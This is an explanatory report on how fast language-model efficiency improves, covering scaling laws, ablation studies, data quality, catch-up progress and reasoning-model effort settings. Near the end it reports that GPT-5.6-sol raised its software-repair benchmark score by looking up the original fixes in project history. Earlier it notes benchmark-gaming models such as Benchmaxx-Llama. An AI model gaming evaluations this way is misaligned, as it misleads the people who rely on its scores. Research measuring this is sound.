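*Hyperloop Transformers* describes another way to save parameters: running the same layers of the network several times. After 12.5 billion training tokens, a looped model with 136 million parameters predicted text slightly better than an ordinary one with 238 million. After 100 billion tokens, it did slightly worse, so most of its size advantage remained after longer training. But as Huang and colleagues point out, looped models repeat the extra computation for every token they generate, so they save memory but don't reduce computation.

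Better data can also lower the minimum if the training text is more useful for the test. Suppose it reduced the constant 1.8172 by 0.02 for the new model, about 1% of the total loss. The minimum would then fall from 10.7 to 7.6 billion parameters. The curve is so flat in this region that a small improvement in loss allows a large reduction in size. A tenfold reduction would still be difficult. If it came entirely from using parameters more efficiently, the constant 482.01 would have to fall by 55%.

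The *Index SLM Technical Report* attributes the recent progress of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to both higher-quality data and training well past the optimum. To separate the two, researchers need to compare models with the same training compute.

### Scores at a fixed training budget

Zhang and colleagues, at Harvard and Stanford, made that comparison across their sample of roughly 7,000 models. For each one, they estimated the compute used to train its base model. They then examined the best scores at each level of compute and whether those scores rose over time.

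The ceiling is the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, as in the researchers' estimates by size. They didn't use the single highest score because it can result from luck or from gaming the benchmark. One model on the leaderboard, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, solved 48% of the hardest problems in MATH, while the next best model built on the same base solved 8%.

The ceiling follows an S-shaped curve:

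$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bz)}}$$

Here $z$ is the logarithm of training compute, and $y_0$, $K$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers estimate for each benchmark. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the fitted ceilings were 56% on MMLU-Pro, 42% on GPQA and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

To test for change over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering successive quarters through March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models from the next scored above it. If nothing had changed, about 2% should have.

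The share stayed within two percentage points of that figure on four of the six tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning. The clearest exception was MATH, where the ceiling rose. Results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, also changed in the early comparison. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best models also stayed below the old curves, with a few exceptions, mainly on MATH.

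On most of the tests, then, the top score for a given amount of training compute was about the same in early 2025 as in mid-2024. That is surprising if better methods reduce the compute needed tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. At that rate, a score that used to take $10^{24}$ FLOP should take only about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP after nine months.

How models enter the sample may explain part of the discrepancy. Most are versions that users have adapted from base models, and their training compute is that of the base model. In the first quarter of 2025, the most common base was still Llama 3 8B, by then nearly a year old. Adapting an old base model cannot reveal much about better ways to train a new one. This explanation is only partial, because the top scores could still come from newer bases, and several new families do appear in the later tests.

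The test is also less strict than it sounds. Being within two percentage points of the expected 2% means that between 0% and 4% of the later models lay above the curve, so twice the expected number could do so without counting as a change. Another measure, which reflects how far the scores lie from the curve, was also stable on the same four tests.

The most serious limitation is the division into periods. The first period covers everything up to June 2024, including both Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 models, so the comparison cannot show whether the ceiling rose between 2022 and early 2024. For those earlier years, experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support the same conclusion, since training for the test explained nearly all of the newer models' lead at equal training compute.

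### How much of the fall in size longer training explains

Puri's tenfold yearly fall in model size is compatible with a nearly constant score at fixed training compute. If the score depended only on training compute, a model a tenth the size trained on ten times as much text would score the same, with a hundred times as many tokens per parameter. That is almost exactly the increase from Chinchilla, at 20 tokens per parameter, to Llama 3 8B, at about 2,000. Meta's training text grew from 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to about 15 trillion for Llama 3, which by the same reasoning would let a model about eight times smaller reach the same score at the same compute.

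Exchanging model size for longer training looks less favourable under the loss formula. With Chinchilla's training compute, a 7-billion-parameter model could read 14 trillion tokens, but by the refitted constants it would only match a Chinchilla-style model of about 29 billion parameters, which would have needed less than a fifth of the compute. If small models do score as well as larger ones with the same training compute, better methods or data must be making up the difference. The best score at a fixed training compute can therefore stay constant despite a research gain, if the models reaching it have become smaller.

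Zhang and colleagues' latest ceilings for a 13-billion-parameter model are 52% on MMLU-Pro and 94% on the hardest MATH problems. Such a model uses $10^{24}$ FLOP if it trains on about 13 trillion tokens, or 1,000 per parameter, which is typical for small models today. For comparison, the curves fitted to all periods together give ceilings for that much compute of 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH.

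On MMLU-Pro the two estimates nearly agree, so longer training is enough to explain how well a 13-billion-parameter model now does. On MATH the base model's training compute leaves a 40-point gap unexplained.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how strongly the ceiling depends on size at the end of their data. If their logarithm is the natural one, a model with 1.3 billion parameters could reach about 73% on the MATH problems but only 27% on MMLU-Pro. These figures are approximate because they come from a simple fitted curve, but they make it unlikely that developers could cut a 13-billion-parameter model's size tenfold with today's methods and keep its MMLU-Pro score.

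Longer training can't produce a tenfold fall in model size every year either. At fixed compute, another tenfold cut from Llama 3 8B would mean training a model with 0.8 billion parameters on 150 trillion tokens, more than five times what Liquid AI used. Huang and colleagues consider high-quality text, rather than computation, to be the main limit on training already. Developers can repeat the text they have, and in one of Huang and colleagues' series of runs, four passes over the same text helped as much as one pass over 3.0 to 3.9 times as much fresh text. Each further repetition adds less. The model size needed for a given score on tests like MMLU-Pro should therefore fall more slowly unless research gains replace the gains from longer training.

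Mathematics is different because most of the progress came from further training after the base model was trained. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH, and that further training closed the gap. They saw no sign that more training compute raised scores on hard mathematics among the closed models in Epoch AI's data.

Among open-weight models released after the leaderboard closed, the best MATH scores for a given amount of training compute rose mainly at the high end of compute and improved little at the low end. Small models can also use a lot of training compute, and Llama 3 8B used more than the larger Chinchilla. The results suggest that a small model needs long training to benefit from the newer methods.

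It is unclear how much of the progress in mathematics comes from research, because the study counts only the computation used to train the base model. It leaves out the computation used for later training, for the longer answers that reasoning models write, and for any larger model that served as a teacher. For example, Meta used its 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve the smaller Llama 3 models, and none of the flagship's training compute counts towards theirs.

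## Which training advances work at small scale: architecture and data tested separately

The best-known estimate of how fast training methods improve comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, they found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total efficiency gain at about 22,000-fold and tried to identify its sources.

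The experiments suggest that efficiency gains help developers of small models less than developers of large ones. Most of the gain from better network designs seems to appear only when a model gets a lot of training compute, while better data helps even very small models.

### A halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues used results for 231 language models on standard collections of text and measured how well each model predicted them. They fitted a version of the *Chinchilla* formula in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

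$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year a model was published and $Y_0$ is a reference year. The constants $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the rates at which better methods raise the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text, respectively. Training compute depends on the product of these two quantities, so the rates add. If the rates were equal, the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text would each double about every 17 months.

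For model size, the split between gains in effective parameters and gains in effective data matters more than the total, because only a gain in effective parameters shrinks the model directly. We can't determine this split from the historical results. Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that most of the progress seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed this.

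The total is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, and Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the method may be biased. The estimated benefit of extra data is smaller in the fit than in experiments with fixed methods. If the fit's estimate is too low, the rest of the benefit is wrongly counted as progress over time. Whitfill's first rough correction makes the estimated progress about nine times slower, which would mean a halving every six years.

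Ho and colleagues' main formula also assumes that an advance saves the same share of compute at every scale. Versions without this assumption predicted held-out results almost as well, so researchers had to train old and new networks side by side to find out whether advances help large training runs more.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, mainly at MIT, began with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, a small version of the 2017 network design that nearly all current language models use. In a series of tests called ablations, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

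| Modern component | What it replaced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling it afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
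| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Less than 1.05 |

None of these changes halves the compute, and together they save less than the separate results suggest. The separate gains from four components multiply to a factor of 3.55, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33. The old components worked reasonably well with one another, so putting a single old component into a modern network overstates how much its replacement contributed.

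The same thing happened in a small-scale comparison of the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9. Multiplying 7.9 by published estimates for three untested advances (2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens) gives about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate is still about 290 times as large.

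An earlier experiment gave similar results with a larger model. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several advances on a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They divided the advances into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help only with a lot of compute. At this small scale, the compute-dependent advances either made no difference or slightly worsened performance.

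*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a member of that team, reports a combined gain of about 3.5 from three compute-independent advances. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one of these, FlashAttention, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations. The 3.5 therefore can't be purely a saving in training compute as defined here.

The compute-dependent advances all changed attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer uses information from earlier tokens. One of them, multi-query attention, reduces the memory attention uses. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson acknowledges that the team classified the advances by combining tests at one small scale with a reading of the literature. The team did not test each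 advance at several scales, which is necessary to support a claim about scale.

### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues did run such a test for the largest change in design. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token within its limit. The researchers trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

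$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

$C$ is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model can reach. The exponent $\alpha$, which measures how quickly extra compute reduces the loss above 1.9, was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The ratio grew because the LSTM has a smaller scaling exponent. Moving from the easier target to the harder one takes $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.093}$, or about 27 times, as much compute for the Transformer, and $(3.4/2.5)^{1/0.067}$, or about 98 times, as much for the LSTM. Every further tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute would multiply the ratio by almost 2.5.

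By contrast, the newer components from the ablations save roughly the same small share of compute at each scale tested, since a Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's.

### A correction that made models smaller

One other advance in the study, a newer rule for dividing training compute between parameters and text, becomes more valuable with scale. The earlier rule, which Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, put most of any increase in compute into parameters. DeepMind's *Chinchilla* work replaced it in 2022 with a rule that increases parameters and text at roughly the same rate. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the two rules do about equally well at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at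 $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023.

This correction also shrinks the model. At that budget, Kaplan's rule calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. By the refitted constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens reaches the same loss. It is more than seven times smaller and takes 2.4 times less training compute. (The saving is lower than 3.7 because Gundlach and colleagues use DeepMind's original constants.)

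The usual relation between compute and size doesn't apply here because the older models had a poor balance between size and training data. Correcting that imbalance produces a gain only once. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule in practice.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

When Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the 2023 budget, the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. The corrected division of compute adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other advances they count add 2.6, most of it from mixture-of-experts models. The product is about 3,360. The first two factors are scale-dependent and account for 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply.

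That is still 6.5 times less than 22,000. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many smaller innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the rest.

All the advances together give someone training with only $10^{16}$ FLOP an estimated efficiency gain of about 20-fold. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain over ten years. Forethought makes a similar comparison using figures from an earlier version of the study, which had a higher total. In that comparison, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically and 155-fold if compute stays at $10^{18}$ FLOP throughout. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

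### Progress that depends on the starting point

The measured speed of progress therefore depends on which older model researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute than the year before and changes nothing else. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. Under Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions, the same model is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no annual improvement.

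For someone who wants a smaller model today, the comparison with an ordinary Transformer is more useful than the one with an LSTM. Small models are already Transformers, so the growing disadvantage of LSTMs can't improve next year's small models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case with a simple equation:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, capability stays at $T^2$ unless the developer also increases training compute. The equation is a deliberate exaggeration, since real advances such as the components in the ablations help a little at fixed compute.

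Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concludes that the eight-month halving is mostly an artefact of the method used to estimate it. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have raised training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models and relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues for this estimate.

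One commenter on the essay objected that the study tested six innovations while the field had produced more than forty. The commenter credited one of the untested innovations, the Muon optimiser, with a factor of about 2 alone. A member of the MIT team replied that the study covers only the period up to the first half of 2023, because its purpose was to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate. Muon and several other innovations the commenter listed came later, so the study cannot show how much design has improved since.

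### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments has 29 million parameters, about 1/275 the size of an 8-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI puts the top of the experiments' range at $10^{18}$ FLOP, and the 2023 budget is 13,000 times larger. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in an exponent into a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent advances still accounted for most of the total each time.

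The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs. In one of the team's checks, turning off dropout, a standard setting, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings could matter as much, and if a better training recipe improved the LSTM's exponent, the extrapolated gap would shrink considerably.

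The measured part of the result is firmer, because the gap between the two designs widened within the range of the experiments. Even without an exact total, this shows that a saving measured in large training runs can overstate what a small run would gain. But the study includes no experiments with data. Ho notes that the best models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain but scale-dependent designs can't easily explain.

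### Better data

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that varied data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of training text and a published model recipe, meaning the network design and training settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection selected using automatic filters.

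The researchers trained models on combinations of training recipes and datasets, using $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Each dataset has its own characteristic loss, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, most of them multiple-choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

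These gains overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than their product, as in the MIT ablations. Multiplying them gives about 44-fold, but the researchers' figure for both changes together is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The researchers describe the effects of recipe and data as mostly independent, but they base that on benchmark scores, where adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation.

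A budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The experiment therefore shows that research into better data improves even small models trained with little compute.

Data counts as "better" here partly because it suits the benchmarks. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps on the benchmarks. Builders of newer collections also train filters to select the text that most improves a model's performance. Some of the factor of 12 may therefore come from the kind of test practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured.

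Gundlach and colleagues cite a smaller figure for larger training runs. In a comparison at $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, most older collections of web text differed in efficiency by less than a factor of 3, although the creators of the newest collection claimed a factor of 10 for it. Neither experiment covers text written by paid experts or generated by other models, both of which companies now use extensively.

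The gain from filtering may also shrink as training compute grows. The two researchers suggest that poor text harms small models more because they have little spare capacity, while a large model can absorb almost anything useful. Filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the claim that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

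The small experiments also miss many innovations in model design that keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, because these may save nothing in a small run.

Byrnes tests his account against nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy puts the cost of training at $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a fall of nearly 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible, though they give data the larger share, as the experiment did.

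### Catching up with a score already reached

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to match a score that someone has already reached. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this catch-up progress. He compared the estimated training compute of models released between 2023 and 2025 with their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

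The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or a weighted average of about 60-fold. The rates for different scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. One pair of models distorted the highest rate. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. A week of improvement in training methods can't explain that difference.

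A critic argued that the high result came from two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The critic said their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so any later model that matched their performance would look like rapid progress. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then conceded the point.

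The critic still considered the method unreliable and likely to overstate progress, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and the estimate ignores the extra computation that reasoning models use per answer. But both the critic and Scher considered the threefold annual gain implied by Ho and colleagues too low for catch-up. Scher forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

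Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher when it used long chains of reasoning. Those long chains made it more expensive to run than the larger model. The base versions, before either model had been trained as an assistant, had similar scores.

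For two base models of similar quality, total size fell by a factor of 2.4, from 72 billion parameters to 30 billion. The densing law predicts a factor of 4 to 5 over the same period. This is only one pair, and the newer model is a mixture of experts with about 3 billion active parameters, so it reduced computation per token much more than memory.

This rapid catch-up and Zhang and colleagues' finding that the best scores at a given training compute barely changed on most tests can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they rest on different benchmarks and models. Scher's index uses each reasoning model at its highest setting, while Zhang and colleagues' first comparison consists mostly of adapted older models. Zhang and colleagues did find progress on hard mathematics, which also raises an average of ten benchmarks.

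None of this evidence shows whether catch-up works equally well at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used the same direct method as a check and found that it had too few starting models, over too narrow a range of compute, to test whether catch-up depends on scale.

Catch-up estimates also leave out the compute used to train a teacher model. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the computation needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. Byrnes attributes most of this fall to distillation from ever better large models. A commenter objected that distillation should give a large improvement only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets a smaller student match an older, larger one. In his hypothetical example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a new flagship performs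 as well as a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an old one.

The commenter accepted that this could happen. If it does, small models can keep improving without new methods, but only while someone keeps training better large models.

### Small models with large training budgets

"Scale-dependent" in these experiments refers to training compute, not model size. The two rose together in the MIT study because every model in the scaling runs was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, but companies don't keep to a fixed ratio. Llama 3 8B used about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, more than 90 times what a model of its size would use at 20 tokens per parameter, so it can benefit from advances that would do little for a small model trained with little compute.

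The correction of Kaplan's 2020 rule is the clearest example. For the training compute of Llama 3 8B, the rule gives a model with about 940 billion parameters, trained on 127 billion tokens. The refitted *Chinchilla* formula predicts a slightly lower loss for the 8-billion-parameter model. The formula may overrate very long training, so this supports only the conclusion that the two models would have similar losses, though the smaller one has less than a hundredth of the parameters.

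It is less certain that longer training can give a small model the full advantage of the Transformer design. Model size and the amount of training text grew together in the experiments, so the results don't show which one increased the advantage. If it was mainly size, training a small model for longer would capture only part of the advantage. Some of the compute in very long training also improves the model little. But matching Llama 3 8B with a *Chinchilla*-style model would still take about ten times the 2023 compute budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain over LSTMs.

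Mixture-of-experts models save computation by adding parameters. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant efficiency gain of 2x, but Forethought cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other of 20x at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Both studies estimate that the gain grows with compute. Since a phone or graphics card still has to hold all the experts, this advance can make a model faster on these devices but doesn't make it small enough to fit.

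Long training may also reduce the benefit of better data. A developer who needs 6 billion tokens for a 290-million-parameter model can use just the best text, but one who needs 15 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model has to accept lower-quality text or repeat the best text many times.

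## OpenAI's o1: how much came from training and how much from longer answers

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which Epoch AI calls the first reasoning model. o1 solved far more maths and science problems than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, although OpenAI probably spent little extra computation on training it. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason better, which may be a research gain, but o1 also wrote much longer answers, which used extra test-time compute.

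### What OpenAI changed

A language model first learns by predicting text, a phase called pre-training. For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning. In the usual form of this method, the model tries a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can check the results.

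OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), only outlines the company's own version. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, to correct its mistakes and to change its approach when one wasn't working. Its accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer.

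OpenAI published these scores for single answers, with o1 at its highest test-time compute setting:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

### What the gain is worth in pre-training compute

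In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It took OpenAI's GPT models and fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ that gives the benchmark score for each amount of pre-training compute. It then read the curve backwards to find the compute that goes with o1's score, and divided by the compute used for GPT-4o:

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{score of o1})}{\text{training compute of GPT-4o}}$$

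The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Early reasoning models gained on the order of 10 on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for AIME. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute, so nearly all of this gain is beyond what the extra compute alone would have produced.

The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o. It also relies on a handful of models, and the method is very sensitive to small differences in score near the top of the scale. On an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, going from 95% to 97% takes more than six times as many doublings of compute as going from 50% to 52%.

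Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes the gains from both to compute. This exaggerates the effect of compute, so matching o1 seems to require less of it than it really would.

Under the *Chinchilla* rule, a tenfold gain corresponds to a model about 3.2 times smaller, if reasoning training helps the smaller model just as much. That figure still includes the benefit of longer answers.

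### Splitting the gain

To separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers, researchers need three versions of a model: the base model, the model after reasoning training with its long reasoning switched off, and the same model with it switched on. Researchers can't make this comparison with OpenAI's models, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close because users can turn its "extended thinking" on or off. Epoch AI treats 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This is plausible because Anthropic describes 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, but the upgrade may include other improvements.

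The total compute-equivalent gain for this pair was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI divided the total by the gain with thinking switched off and found that training and thinking contributed about equally. Because the two gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 each.

However, even with thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so some of what Epoch AI counts as the effect of training is the effect of longer answers.

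Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used the same data to compare the models at equal answer length. He drew a line through 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths and extended it to the length of 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between that line and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training alone.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
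|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares are approximate because they assume a straight line, which can't continue to 100%. Ord found that with a curve, the training gain would still be much smaller than the gain from longer answers. His comparison suits the question here better, because a research gain has to raise the score without more test-time compute. By that standard, training alone added only 4 to 9 points.

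The training still matters, because a model without it gains little from extra computation. When OpenAI had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 9.3% to only 13.4%. Reasoning training let o1 benefit from long answers, which then produced most of the improvement.

Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

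The Claude figures also allow a rough estimate of how much computation it takes to replace model size with reasoning. Extended thinking made 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times longer than without it, and so roughly 20 to 60 times longer than 3.5 Sonnet's. If a model 3.2 times smaller matches the old score by writing 30 times as many tokens, the whole answer takes about nine times as much computation, even though each token takes 3.2 times less.

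### Training with thinking switched off

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirms that "thinking off" is a poor measure of what training adds. The study used three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. The researchers gave the models further reinforcement learning without the long reasoning and tested them on 90 AIME problems.

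The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". With thinking switched on, the original model had already scored 74%, using 16,000 to 18,000 tokens.

To find out whether the model had learned anything new, Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the changes training had made to its parameters. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the 74% of the original thinking mode. They also found a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes, and resetting it to its values in the original model removed 75% of the gain. Most of the apparent improvement came from reasoning the model could already do.

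*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a similar argument about the original step from a base model to a reasoning model. Its experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning mechanisms it already has. If that is right, pre-training limits what longer answers can achieve.

### Effort settings in the models of 2026

Many current models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. Tests that vary this setting measure only the effect of test-time compute, because the trained model stays the same. Outsiders can't repeat the three-way comparison because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their base models private.

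More reasoning effort can produce very large gains. On a maze-solving test in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with no reasoning, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium, while the Claude models solved between 2 and 6 at every setting. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data work for large companies, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.6 at low effort and 59.5 at the highest level tested, but some other models did best at medium.

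The first increases in effort usually help most. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test of spatial tasks, measured Claude Opus 5 at four effort levels. Going from low to medium took about 6,400 extra tokens for each percentage point gained, and going from high to maximum took about 17,000. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gained only 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond going from high to extra-high effort.

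More effort can also lower a score. Mühlbacher (2026), in *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, found that three of four leading models scored the same or lower at higher effort on a benchmark of research tasks.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of these settings, tested eight models on mathematics, science questions, software repair and tasks in a computer terminal. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol solved five terminal tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. The researchers ran each of these tasks only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such losses occurred about as often as expected by chance, so the higher setting may not have been worse.

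The models did not stop early on easy problems. Even tasks that a model solved at every setting became up to 42 times more expensive at the highest setting.

Some of the benefit of high effort also came from looking up existing answers. In the software test, the original fix was still in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%.

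A model that works in many steps can make up for less reasoning by taking more steps. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. Comparing results with reasoning off and on is therefore not a reliable way to measure the effect of more computation.

### What a long answer costs

Computation per answer is about 2 × active parameters × tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters that writes 20,000 tokens uses

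$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 20{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ FLOP}$$

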